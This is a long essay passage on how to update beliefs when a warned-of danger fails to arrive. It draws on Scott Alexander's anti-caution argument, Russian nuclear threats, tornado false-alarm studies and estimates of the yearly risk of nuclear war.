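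Small risks take far longer to tell apart. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander compares two theories about Vladimir Putin. In one, each new type of weapon that the United States gives Ukraine carries a 2% chance that he will use a tactical nuclear weapon, and in the other it carries none. Alexander lists three such weapons that Ukraine received without a nuclear strike. Someone who began with even odds should still give the dangerous theory a 48.5% chance of being true. Shifting the odds tenfold towards the safe theory would take about 114 weapons without a strike. For any small risk h compared with zero risk, the number needed is roughly 2.3 divided by h. The calculation assumes that every weapon is equally likely to provoke a strike. If later weapons are more provocative, the early ones are even less informative about them.

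*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) applied the same reasoning to AI. It treats each year since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field of research, as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias. If the chance of AI were 10% each year, the probability of 56 years without it would be only 0.3%. At 1% a year the probability is 57%, and at one in a million it is almost 100%. The 56 years without AI were therefore strong evidence against a 10% annual chance, but weak evidence about whether to expect AI in a century or in a million years. The paper offers this only as a starting point for weighing other evidence. That evidence is important because AI researchers make progress from year to year, so the annual chance may not stay fixed as a coin's bias does.

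### Castro and the actuarial table

In all these examples, if the event is coming at all, its hazard rate stays the same from one trial to the next. Alexander's example of a rising hazard rate is Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader who died in 2016 at ninety. If a pundit predicts that Castro will die this year and he doesn't, Alexander advises going back to the actuarial table. The US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* puts a man's chance of dying within a year at 15.9% at ninety and 17.7% at ninety-one. Castro's surviving the year should therefore make people slightly more worried about the next one, whereas a year without the event makes Cara less worried.

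The difference arises because actuaries have data on millions of deaths and know how the risk rises with age, so they learn almost nothing about that risk from one old man's survival. They may learn something about the man, since the table averages over the healthy and the dying, and a ninety-year-old in good health has a better chance of surviving than the average. Cara doesn't know the rate, and quiet years are her only evidence about it.

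Alexander wants people to start with a similar rising curve for Putin's response to provocation and for the power of AI. He has a good case that both risks rise. But nobody has a table for either, and the disagreement is usually about how fast the curve rises. Someone who assumes a steep curve can treat every quiet year as proof that the next will be more dangerous, but this is justified only if they have evidence for the curve besides the quiet years.

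Even a believer with a good curve should switch to "never" eventually. By Bayes' rule, "never" becomes the more likely answer once

1 − G(t) < (1 − p)/p

The left-hand side is the chance of having to wait this long, according to the believer's own timing distribution. The right-hand side is the initial odds on "never". For Dan the odds were 1 to 99, and he reached that point on day 990. Someone who gave "never" a probability of zero will not reach it. Falk and colleagues use the example of Sherlock Holmes, who is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. However many empty busts he smashes, he must remain certain that the pearl is in one of the others.

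Suppose someone had thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the ninety-year-old Castro was immortal. At the table's rates, a man of ninety has a 5% chance of reaching 100, about one in 10,000 of reaching 110, and less than one in two million of reaching 115. If Castro had reached 114, this person would have concluded by the rule that he was immortal. Someone who had started at one in a billion would have reached the same conclusion only four years later. Both would probably have been wrong, since Jeanne Calment lived to 122, according to official records. Long before reaching that conclusion, they should have suspected that the table was unreliable at extreme ages or that Castro's birth certificate was wrong.

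When a predicted event doesn't happen on time, people should usually doubt the timing before they doubt that the event will happen. At Parkfield, California, for example, the largest earthquakes since 1857 seemed to come about every 22 years, according to the US Geological Survey. In 1985 the seismologists Bakun and Lindh gave a 95% chance that the next would strike between 1985 and 1993, but it didn't. In *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, Savage (1993) objected that the forecast relied on five of the six known earthquakes, leaving out one in 1934 that didn't fit the pattern, and ignored simpler explanations of the record. He also noticed that the forecasters hadn't updated on the quiet years they had already seen, so their interval still allowed for an earthquake before 1985. With that correction, the 95% period would have ended in October 1991.

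Suppose someone in 1985 had been 90% sure of the regular pattern and had given the other 10% to earthquakes that strike at random, once every 22 years on average. Nine years without an earthquake had a 5% chance under the first theory and about a 66% chance under the second. By the end of 1993, this person should have been only about 40% sure of the pattern, but still certain that an earthquake would come. It came on 28 September 2004 (*Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, 2005). In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, Jackson and Kagan (2006) did not count it as a late success, because it differed in character from the earthquake forecast and a simple hypothesis without the regular pattern would also have led people to expect it.

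Doctors can sometimes estimate the probability that an event will never happen. Ordinary survival statistics assume that every patient will eventually suffer the relapse or death under study. *Identification of Risk Factors for Relapse in Childhood Leukemia* describes an alternative, called a mixture cure model, in which some patients never will. Its formula for the chance of no relapse by time t is the denominator of the fraction given above for Dan. Researchers recognise the cured group when the survival curve goes flat. *Quantifying statistical cure in unresectable locally advanced esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* found that the curve flattened about 6.7 years after treatment for one type of oesophageal cancer, and estimated that 10.4% of patients were cured. Fewer than 60% of those who survived five years counted as cured, so surviving that long was weaker evidence of a cure than patients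 might hope. Someone forecasting a single war or invention has only one case to watch, so they can't use a survival curve to estimate the chance that it will never happen.

### Worry that people can see coming

Eva thinks there is a 5% chance of war between two neighbouring countries before 2040. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that one of them will have built an invasion fleet by 2035, and she admits that seeing the fleet would raise her estimate of war to 30%. These estimates are inconsistent, because even if war is impossible without the fleet, an 80% chance of a 30% risk gives a 24% chance of war. Eva should either raise her estimate now or explain why she would be overreacting if she raised it to 30% on seeing the fleet.

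A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, each weighted by its likelihood. This limits how much alarm anyone can expect to feel. If Eva thinks a catastrophe is 1% likely, she can see at most a one-in-ten chance that she will ever think it 10% likely, because a greater chance would by itself push the average above 1%. This is awkward for people who dismiss the dangers of AI but fully expect much more capable systems within a few years and suspect that those systems would frighten them. They already have most of the information that would change their minds. They can consistently stay calm only if they think the fear would be a mistake, just as someone who panics on cliff paths may be right to trust the estimate of the danger they made at home.

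Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that rational people can often tell which way their forecast will probably move, because it only has to stay the same on average. A likely small move in one direction can balance an unlikely large move in the other. Lewis is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has mocked people who update in predictable directions and wants his own beliefs to follow "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect".

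Ben gives the event a 9.6% chance of happening within ten years. If the first year passes without it, the chance that it happens in the nine years left is 8.6%. He is 99% sure that his estimate will fall in this way, but he can't lower it in advance, because there is a 1% chance that the event happens and the estimate rises to 100%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 9.6%. Forecasters who answer questions with a deadline routinely lower their estimates slightly as the weeks pass, because less time is left for the event to happen.

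The pattern also appears where no deadline is running out. Lewis imagines someone who thought in January 2022 that French president Emmanuel Macron had a 60% chance of re-election. If Macron was the favourite, the next piece of news would probably be good for him. Good news might raise the estimate to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average of the possible new estimates is still 60%, so the forecaster should stay at 60% even though the estimate will probably rise.

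So Eva can't solve her problem by saying that predictable updates are fine. Once she has raised her estimate to 24%, she can still say it is 80% likely that she will become more worried, because her estimate will rise to 30% if the country builds the fleet and fall to zero if it doesn't. She couldn't say this at 5%, because even a fall to zero wouldn't offset an 80% chance of a rise to 30%.

An observer who sees only that a forecast keeps moving in one direction therefore can't tell whether the forecaster is slow to learn. In *Learning about the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024) found that professional forecasts of interest rates, and official American forecasts of economic growth, contain the kinds of biases and predictable errors that people would also produce if they applied Bayes' rule correctly while still learning how the economy worked. It is just as hard to tell who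 was ahead of the consensus. If the right probability for each of ten questions is 90% and someone says 99% to all of them, the consensus will probably move towards that person about nine times. They will look far-sighted on those nine questions, but a scoring rule that counts all ten will still rank them below the people who said 90%.

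## Does a warning that did not come true discredit the next one?

Someone who expects a danger but doesn't know its date has to warn people before it arrives, so most of their warnings will come too early. Listeners may then dismiss later warnings and be unprepared when the danger comes. Scott Alexander discusses this problem in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, published in late 2024. His main example is a patient who wants to try 100 milligrams of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether that dose is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 milligrams and again at 500. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

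Alexander concludes that if something is bound to happen eventually, someone who says it might happen now hasn't been proved wrong when it doesn't. To see why, suppose the doctor thinks the fatal dose is equally likely to be any amount up to 2,000 milligrams.

| Step | Chance that it kills a patient who has survived so far |
|---|---|
| 0 to 100 mg | 5% |
| 100 to 250 mg | 8% |
| 250 to 500 mg | 14% |
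| 500 to 1,000 mg | 33% |

The doctor always thought the patient would probably survive the first three doses, since the chance of that was 75%, so the patient's survival is little evidence against the doctor. The fourth warning is the most serious because the risk has risen, mainly because the patient takes bigger and bigger steps. Going from 500 to 550 would have carried a risk of only 3%. The patient should have paid less attention to how many warnings had not come true and more to how far the next dose exceeded any already tested.

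Alexander thinks he made the patient's mistake about Joe Biden. Republicans said in 2020 and 2022 that Biden had dementia, and each time a good public performance seemed to prove them wrong, so Alexander ignored them when they said it again in 2024. He now thinks he should have relied on the rate at which old men develop dementia, about 4% a year by his estimate. That gave an 8% chance that Biden had developed it in the two years since Alexander last considered the question, though he cites no diagnosis. Readers added that mental decline is gradual, with good days and bad ones, so a single good speech is weak evidence. Some thought how rarely Biden appeared in the media should have worried people more than anything Republicans said.

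Alexander's third case is SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed in September 2024. He says it would have required exhaustive safety tests for any AI trained with more than 10^25 calculations. He says opponents replied that safety advocates had already panicked at 10^23 and 10^24 calculations, and nothing had happened.

His figure is ten times too low. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, as published by ETO AGORA, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of over $100 million. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the bill had a lower threshold of three times 10^25, but only for further training of a model it already covered. The correction helps his argument, because the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, wrote on his California Senate page that a system above the threshold would be "substantially more powerful than any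 system that exists today". The bill therefore didn't imply that existing models were dangerous. It called for checks on more powerful ones, much as the doctor wanted a check before the next dose.

It is also unclear who made the failed predictions. One critic in the comments on Astral Codex Ten had assumed such predictions existed but admitted having no idea where to find them.

### Why 90% loses credit faster than 2%

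Alexander thinks some repeated warnings don't deserve a hearing. He imagines a pundit called Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will rule as dictators if they win. They win several times without doing so. He thinks people can fairly stop listening to her, because the risk of dictatorship doesn't rise with each election the way the risk of poisoning rises with a larger dose.

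How fast a warner should lose credibility when the event she warned of doesn't happen depends on the probability she gave it. Suppose a listener starts with even odds between her theory and one on which the event can't happen.

| Probability the warner gives each time | Credence in the warner after 1 quiet occasion | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 20% | 44% | 34% | 10% |
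| 50% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% | almost 0 |

Alexander gives an example in which the listener puts the chance of dictatorship at 0.00001% per term, Penny puts it at 90%, and the listener initially thinks both estimates are equally likely to be right. The listener's combined estimate is then 45%, and it should fall to 0.09% after three terms without a dictatorship.

The top row shows Alexander's dangerous theory about Vladimir Putin, in which each new type of weapon sent to Ukraine carries a 2% chance of a nuclear strike. Someone who started with even odds that the theory was true would have put the risk of the first delivery at 1%. After three deliveries without a strike, they would put the risk of a fourth at 0.97%.

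In explaining why Penny differs from the doctor, Alexander conflates whether the next warning is more serious than the last with how much credibility the warner has lost. Only the first depends on whether the danger is growing. If Penny had said 2%, she would have kept her credibility about as well as the people who worried about Putin. A constant danger can also be worth repeated warnings, because the risk adds up over time. One reader supposed that a given American party has a one in eight chance of winning the House, the Senate and the presidency together at each election. That party would then have an even chance of doing so within about 21 years.

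Most people who give warnings don't attach a number to them. Someone who says only that something might happen can't lose credibility if it doesn't happen, but can't gain any if it does. One reader complained that predictions of danger from AGI are like predictions of the Second Coming, whose day and hour no one knows.

A warning of a 2% risk is almost as hard to refute, which is a good reason to ask where the 2% came from. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* similarly argues that claims of near-term existential risk are implausible to begin with, and that they should be given a low probability until someone offers extended and rigorous arguments for them. Alexander shows that quiet years can't do much to discredit a warning of a small risk, but he still needs other evidence that the risk was ever as high as 2%.

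### What if there is no line, or the line moves?

Alexander says some provocation, such as a nuclear attack on Moscow, would obviously start a world war, so the only question is where the line is. His critics answered that even if an attack on Moscow would cross the line, the next shipment of missiles may not come anywhere near it. One added that states don't inevitably escalate as provocations mount, and that eventually one side in a war sues for peace. History gives this some support. *Кремль лякає ядерною війною* (2026), a Ukrainian commentary, lists nuclear powers that failed against opponents without nuclear weapons: France in Algeria, the United States and China in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union and later the United States in Afghanistan. None of them used a nuclear weapon to avoid defeat. Unlike Russia in Ukraine, though, none of them was fighting next to its own capital region, and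 only France, which treated Algeria as part of France, was fighting for land it had declared its own.

We can test this objection with the doctor's numbers. Suppose the doctor had started with even odds that the drug was harmless at any dose. After the patient survived 500 milligrams, the chance that it was harmless would have risen to 57%. The chance that the jump to 1,000 milligrams would kill the patient would still be 14%, compared with 2.5% for the first dose. So the argument for caution holds even if we aren't certain that a line exists, as long as the next step is large.

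One reader applied this approach to Putin. The reader gave a 40% chance that Russia's missiles had rusted and wouldn't fly, 20% that only a nuclear attack on Moscow would provoke a launch, and 20% that Putin would do as he threatened. The last 20% was spread evenly over 200 provocations, at 0.1% each. The reader then supposed that Putin had made 136 threats without acting on them, and gave the 137th provocation a 0.1% chance of triggering a launch. The correct figure is 0.15%, because the 136 threats without a launch rule out possibilities that held about a third of the original probability, and the rest must be scaled up to total 100%. The chance of a launch at some point in the remaining 64 provocations is nearly 10%. Even a sceptic who gave most of the probability to "never" should therefore see some danger in further provocation.

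Other readers objected that caution can also do harm. If the West withholds weapons, Russia may win and attack another neighbour. If the United States slows down AI, China may not, and people will go on dying of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. Alexander's arithmetic leaves out these harms, which matter more than the updating. At a risk of 0.97%, sending the fourth weapon is worthwhile if a nuclear strike would do less than about 103 times as much harm as the weapon would do good. Three deliveries without a nuclear strike raised that figure only from 100, which is too small a change to settle a disagreement between someone who puts the ratio at ten and someone who puts it at ten thousand.

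Some arguments against caution also warn of a growing danger. One reader predicted that Russia would take Moldova, then Georgia, then a small piece of a NATO country, with each success making the next more likely. Another replied that three years of war had worn down the Russian army too much for that. If Alexander is right that nobody should dismiss a warning of nuclear war because it hasn't happened yet, then nobody should dismiss the warning about Russian expansion for that reason either.

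The strongest objection to his rising curve is that the red line may move. One reader thought Putin's threats had lost their force because he had made them so loudly early in the war, so letting Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia was safer in late 2024 than it would have been in 2022. If so, each step makes the next one less dangerous, and the total risk may stay small however many steps there are. The same reader argued that people who had practised stopping misuse with many AI systems trained with 10^26 calculations could probably contain one trained with 10^27. Another reader doubted this, because those systems would belong to rival companies and countries that were busy using them against each other.

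A moving line could also make later steps more dangerous, because a leader whose threats nobody believes any more may decide to carry one out. Both accounts predict a quiet period before any strike, so the lack of strikes so far can't by itself show which is right.

### Russia's red lines since 2022

*The limits of nuclear threats* (Podvig, 2026) traces Russia's threats from the first day of its invasion of Ukraine, 24 February 2022, when Putin threatened anyone who stood in his way with consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he ordered a higher state of readiness for Russia's strategic nuclear forces. The UN General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to deplore the order. Russian officials then denied any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and began referring to the conditions in Russia's published doctrine. Podvig's account is some evidence that the foreign reaction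 made the threats harder to carry out, or at least harder to repeat.

American fears peaked that autumn. Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024) reports that in September 2022 US intelligence saw a 50% chance that Putin would use a tactical nuclear weapon if Ukraine surrounded the Russian troops in Kherson. Russia withdrew them across the Dnipro river in November, so that condition was never met. We therefore learn very little from the outcome about whether the analysts were right, though someone who remembers the estimate as an unconditional 50% will think they were wrong and should lose credit. Nor does the outcome do much to test a warning that Barry Posen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave days after the invasion. He said nuclear escalation would come into play if the campaign began to look like a military catastrophe for Russia. The Ukrainian commentary replies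 that neither Kyiv nor the West ever set out to inflict one.

Western governments kept sending Ukraine more powerful weapons: HIMARS rocket launchers in 2022, modern Western tanks and the first ATACMS missiles in 2023, and F-16 fighters in 2024. In November 2024 the United States let Ukraine fire ATACMS into Russia. Within days, Russia responded by publishing a broader nuclear doctrine and firing a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the city of Dnipro. So the claim that nothing happened is true only in the sense that Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

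Russia has widened its stated grounds for using nuclear weapons. *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари дронами* (2026) reports an assessment of the new doctrine by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The doctrine allows Russia to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack that threatens its territorial integrity or that of Belarus, or on receiving word that drones and missiles are crossing its border in large numbers. Ukraine has been making heavy drone and missile strikes on Russia for years, and Russia still hasn't launched a nuclear strike.

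Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote in a November 2026 article that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia could consider a nuclear strike (Sanders, 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*). But he added that Russia had not yet seen a "direct necessity" for one. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the Kremlin makes such threats to frighten Western governments into restraining Ukraine.

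This record counts heavily against the view that Russia will use nuclear weapons whenever someone crosses a line it has announced. Anyone who held that view should have predicted nuclear use with near certainty each time, like Penny's 90%, so the view should have lost credibility just as fast. nra.lv's *Krievijas kodolšantāža*, a Latvian article of December 2026, describes the threats as predictable and banal. Much of the commentary that Alexander attacked was probably making this point. One reader looked up the seven links he gave and found that they were all tweets, the first of which said only that nuclear blackmail is a regular feature of Russian foreign policy. Someone can consistently think that Putin's threats are worthless as forecasts and that each new weapon still carries some small risk.

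How much the record counts against a small risk depends on what counts as an opportunity for the event to happen. Ten new types of weapon without a strike would lower the probability of Alexander's dangerous theory from 50% to 45%. If the theory's 2% chance of a strike applied to each month of the war instead, the 57 months to late November 2026 would lower that probability to 24%. If it applied to each night of Ukrainian attacks on Russia, the probability would fall almost to zero. Alexander chose to count weapons, and nobody has shown that this is the right unit.

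The record also reflects a cautious policy. Western leaders refused to impose a no-fly zone in 2022. They waited until the second year of the war to send ATACMS missiles, first sent a shorter-range version, and waited another year to allow their use deep inside Russia. If they put off the steps that seemed most likely to provoke Putin, then the deliveries that passed without escalation were the ones they had already judged fairly safe. Those deliveries are weak evidence of what would have happened if the West had sent everything at once. A reader made a similar point about security guards, who can look like a waste of money when nothing happens, even if they are the reason nothing happened.

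Recent Russian statements have both raised and played down the risk of nuclear war. In November 2026 Putin signed a declaration with Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that a nuclear war cannot be won and should never be fought. Later that month Dmitry Polyansky, Russia's envoy to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, accused NATO of rehearsing "a direct path to nuclear war". Lemon's *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War ‘Inching Closer’ With NATO* notes that a day earlier Jared Kushner, Trump's envoy, had praised Putin for not using nuclear weapons. Kushner said Putin had assured American negotiators that he didn't intend to. A government that wants to frighten its enemies without fighting them has reason to say all these things, whatever the risk is.

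### Do people stop listening?

How much credibility a warner should lose is a separate question from how much they actually lose. The best evidence on actual losses comes from American tornado warnings. About three in four are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area during the period the warning covers.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different shares of false alarms. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. The paper also found that longer notice saves lives to about the same extent. This suggests that forecasters couldn't reduce casualties by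 warning more readily or by waiting until they were surer.

That study counted casualties, so it gave only indirect evidence that people had ignored the warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents within weeks of 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. The odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower for each additional ten percentage points in the county's false-alarm ratio.

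Yet most residents thought false alarms were rare. Asked to rate their frequency from one to ten, 65% answered one or two, although over half the warnings in most of these areas were false. How common people thought false alarms were did not predict what they did. If people don't think the false alarms happened, it's hard to see how those alarms could teach them to distrust warnings. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result, and only 11% of the households they tried took part.

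*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four online surveys of about 4,000 adults in the southeastern United States. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of local warnings were false, but the actual rate was about 87%. The actual rate did not predict whether they had taken protective action, and those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have done so. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess them. People may overstate how well they would respond. The surveys were also a weak test of the effect because about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, which left less variation in false-alarm rates to compare.

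James Spann, a television weather forecaster in Birmingham, Alabama, is certain that false alarms killed people there in 2011. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, almost 80% of the city's warnings had been false. But that rate is barely above the national average, so it can't explain why Birmingham suffered more than other places.

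Together, the studies make a modest effect likely but not certain. It is also unclear how far their findings apply to warnings of war or AI. People in Alabama hear many tornado warnings and know that tornadoes do come, whereas nobody has heard a warning of nuclear war between great powers that proved right. Going down to the basement also takes only a few minutes, so even a warning that is usually wrong is worth obeying. Withholding weapons from a country at war has much more serious consequences, so someone who refuses to do it may still have understood the warning.

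The surveys are more useful for showing that people mean different things by "false alarm". When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define it, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and some of them mentioned lies. Alexander's doctor gave reasonable warnings, but the patient took them as warnings that nobody should have given.

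Stating a probability may help people judge a warning that did not come true. In an experiment at the University of Washington, LeClerc and Joslyn asked people to decide whether to salt roads against overnight frost, with virtual money at stake. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes the results. When the share of false alarms rose from 64% to 68%, participants trusted the advice less, followed it less often and earned less. Lim and colleagues note that lowering the share of false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. Adding the probability of frost to the advice worked better. Someone told that the chance of an event is 2% has no reason to feel deceived when it doesn't happen, since that is the expected result 49 times out of 50.

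## Does a constant yearly risk make nuclear war inevitable?

In a 1960 address, the British novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist, warned that nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years unless governments agreed to limit them. Later writers have treated this forecast as simply wrong. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, reports that Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". John Mueller (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, lists the forecast among many nuclear fears that never came true.

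Snow was more careful than that in his address, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He thought governments would run some risk if they accepted limits on nuclear weapons, starting with an agreement to stop tests. He claimed certainty only for the case in which they reached no agreement, the arms race accelerated and more countries joined it. Then China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and within ten "some of those bombs are going off". He was predicting explosions through accident, folly or madness, rather than a war, and the phrase "mathematical certainty" doesn't occur in the address.

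Events only partly met Snow's conditions. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop all nuclear tests except underground ones, but kept building weapons. China tested a bomb in 1964, and no other country openly joined the nuclear powers in the rest of the decade. No nuclear bomb exploded in war or by accident. The 1960s were therefore a poor test of his claim about an unrestrained arms race.

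Snow's date is harder to defend. He said he knew "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough states made enough weapons, some would blow up. This is a claim about what will happen eventually, and putting a date on it requires a yearly risk, which he didn't give. If "certainty" means a 99% chance, certainty within ten years requires a yearly risk of about 37%. Nye recalls that many people thought a war within a century would justify Snow's exaggeration. A 99% chance within a century requires a yearly risk of 4.5%, and at that rate the 66 years since the address had a 5% chance of passing without a war.

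### Hellman's time horizon

In *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for his students, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman (2012) says the right question is how likely a nuclear war is each year. He inverts that probability to get what he calls the *time horizon*. If the risk is one in a thousand each year, the time horizon is 1,000 years.

| Time horizon | Yearly risk | Chance that a child born today dies in a nuclear war | Nuclear power plants around your town with the same risk | Skydiving with the same risk |
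|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | almost 100% | 100,000 | 30 times a day |
| 100 years | 1% | 50% | 10,000 | 3 times a day |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 10% | 1,000 | twice a week |
| 10,000 years | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | once a month |
| 100,000 years | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10 | once a year |

Hellman rounds heavily in these comparisons. He assumes that a modern plant has at most a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure each year, that one skydive in 100,000 is fatal, and that a full-scale nuclear war would kill most people.

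If the rate never changes, the time horizon is the average wait, so Ben's is 100 years. Hellman warns that a 1,000-year time horizon doesn't predict that humanity will last 1,000 years, because the risk varies. He uses the time horizon to show that a period that sounds safe may not be. He suspects that the vast majority of people would reject any time horizon shorter than 10,000 years.

### Four steps from Cuba to nuclear war

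Hellman made his first estimate of the actual risk in 2008. He was working alone, so he considered only crises over Cuba, and he divided the path to war into four steps.

| Step | Hellman's figure | Yearly probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could set off a crisis over Cuba | 3 times in 50 years | 6% |
| It does set off a crisis | 1 in 3 | 2% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | 0.2–1% |
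| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% | 0.02–0.5% |

The three possible triggers were the American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and an American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the missiles in Turkey contributed to a crisis, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. These figures are based on history, but on only a few events. The other two figures are judgements, because no crisis between nuclear powers has yet led to the use of nuclear weapons.

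Hellman based his estimate of the chance that such a crisis goes nuclear on the judgments of people who had helped manage the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 "somewhere between one out of three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted Bundy's and Dillon's views because they didn't know that the Soviet submarines American destroyers forced to the surface were carrying nuclear torpedoes, or that one captain considered using his. They also didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons that could have repelled the invasion many Americans were urging.

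These are good reasons to think Bundy's 1% was too low, but they don't show by how much. Other facts from the same history would have reassured him. According to a passage in the handout, when the Kremlin expected an American invasion, it considered letting its commander in Cuba use the battlefield weapons, then ordered him not to.

This gives a time horizon of 200 to 5,000 years, or a lifetime risk of 1.5% to 33% for a newborn child. Hellman calls this a lower bound on the risk because it leaves out every crisis that doesn't involve Cuba. But this is true only if his two judgements are not too high. Using Bundy's 1% instead of 10% lowers the bottom of the range to 0.002% a year, a time horizon of 50,000 years, which meets the standard Hellman thinks most people would set.

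### How dangerous was October 1962?

Hellman later used a simpler method in his essay in *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), looking for upper and lower limits on the yearly risk of full-scale war. He ruled out anything above 10% because the world had survived about 60 years of nuclear deterrence. He ruled out anything below 0.1% because that would mean present policies could be expected to last about 1,000 years, and he expected around ten crises as bad as the Cuban missile crisis in that time. That left 1% as the estimate to the nearest power of ten, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%.

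The upper limit of 10% a year is sound, because it would leave only a 0.2% chance of 60 years without a nuclear war. The lower limit again depends on the Cuban missile crisis. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman reasons that one such crisis in 66 years means about fifteen in 1,000 years, and that at least one of the fifteen would probably end in nuclear war. That is almost certain if each crisis carries Kennedy's odds of war, but the chance is 14% with Bundy's odds. The yearly risk from such crises is then about 0.015%, far below Hellman's limit. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would move the middle of his range from 1% to about 0.3%.

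Mueller, by contrast, argues that since none of the feared disasters has happened, either we are "the luckiest people in history" or people have overstated the risks. The table tests this argument by counting from 1955, which Hellman gives as the start of nuclear deterrence, and by assuming a newborn will live 85 years.

| Yearly risk | Chance of no nuclear war from 1955 to 2026 | Chance of one in the next 85 years |
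|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 8% |
| 0.3% | 81% | 23% |
| 1% | 49% | 57% |
| 3% | 12% | 92% |
| 10% | 0.06% | over 99.9% |

If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of getting this far without one would have been about even. Mueller's argument counts against Snow's ten-year prediction and against an estimate of 10% a year, but only weakly against Hellman's estimate. Someone who began undecided between 1% and 0.1% should now favour 0.1% by a little less than two to one.

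In *What Are the Odds?*, Carl Lundgren (2013) estimated the risk of nuclear war from both the years without one and the record of crises. He gave Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates equal weight, which put the chance that the Cuban crisis would lead to nuclear war at 21%. He lowered this to 11.5% because the crisis passed without a major attack or a nuclear war, then to 7.5% because other Cold War crises also passed. After adding the risks of a false alarm and of a conventional war turning nuclear, he estimated a 61% chance of nuclear war over the whole Cold War, or 2.1% a year. When he counted only the crises and false alarms that occurred, he got 44%, or 1.3% a year.

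These figures depend heavily on Lundgren's assumptions. When he changed ten of them by a factor of two, the 61% fell to 16% with every change in the optimistic direction and rose to 95% with every change in the pessimistic direction. The figures also depend on one incident in September 1983, when Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he had no proof. Lundgren counts this as a mistake by the Soviet command, since its procedures called for Petrov to report an attack. Without the incident, his estimate of the risk from false alarms falls from 35% to 15%, which would bring the 44% down to about 27%.

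Weiner (2023) gives two explanations for why such incidents ended safely. The usual one is that the safeguards worked and sensible people chose not to launch. The other, which Weiner credits to Benoît Pelopidas, is luck. Petrov's case fits either explanation. The incident is reassuring if almost any officer in his position would have done the same, but if few would have, Lundgren is right to give it so much weight. Nobody can test this by rerunning the night with a different officer, though Hellman attempts a similar comparison for the submarine in 1962. One of the two officers he considers wanted to use the torpedo, so he thinks a probability of around 25% for its use would be reasonable, but with a sample of two it could as easily be 5%.

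### Are the numbers needed?

Vinton Cerf, an old friend of Hellman's who helped design the internet, thinks people can see the danger without the mathematics. He says many people find mathematical arguments confusing, and others will twist or dispute whatever number comes out. He prefers a story Hellman made up, in which a man wearing an explosive vest sits down beside you. The man explains that he isn't a suicide bomber, because the buttons that set off the vest are in Washington and Moscow. You would still get away from him as fast as you could. One reader of the essay replied that people have nowhere to go to escape nuclear weapons.

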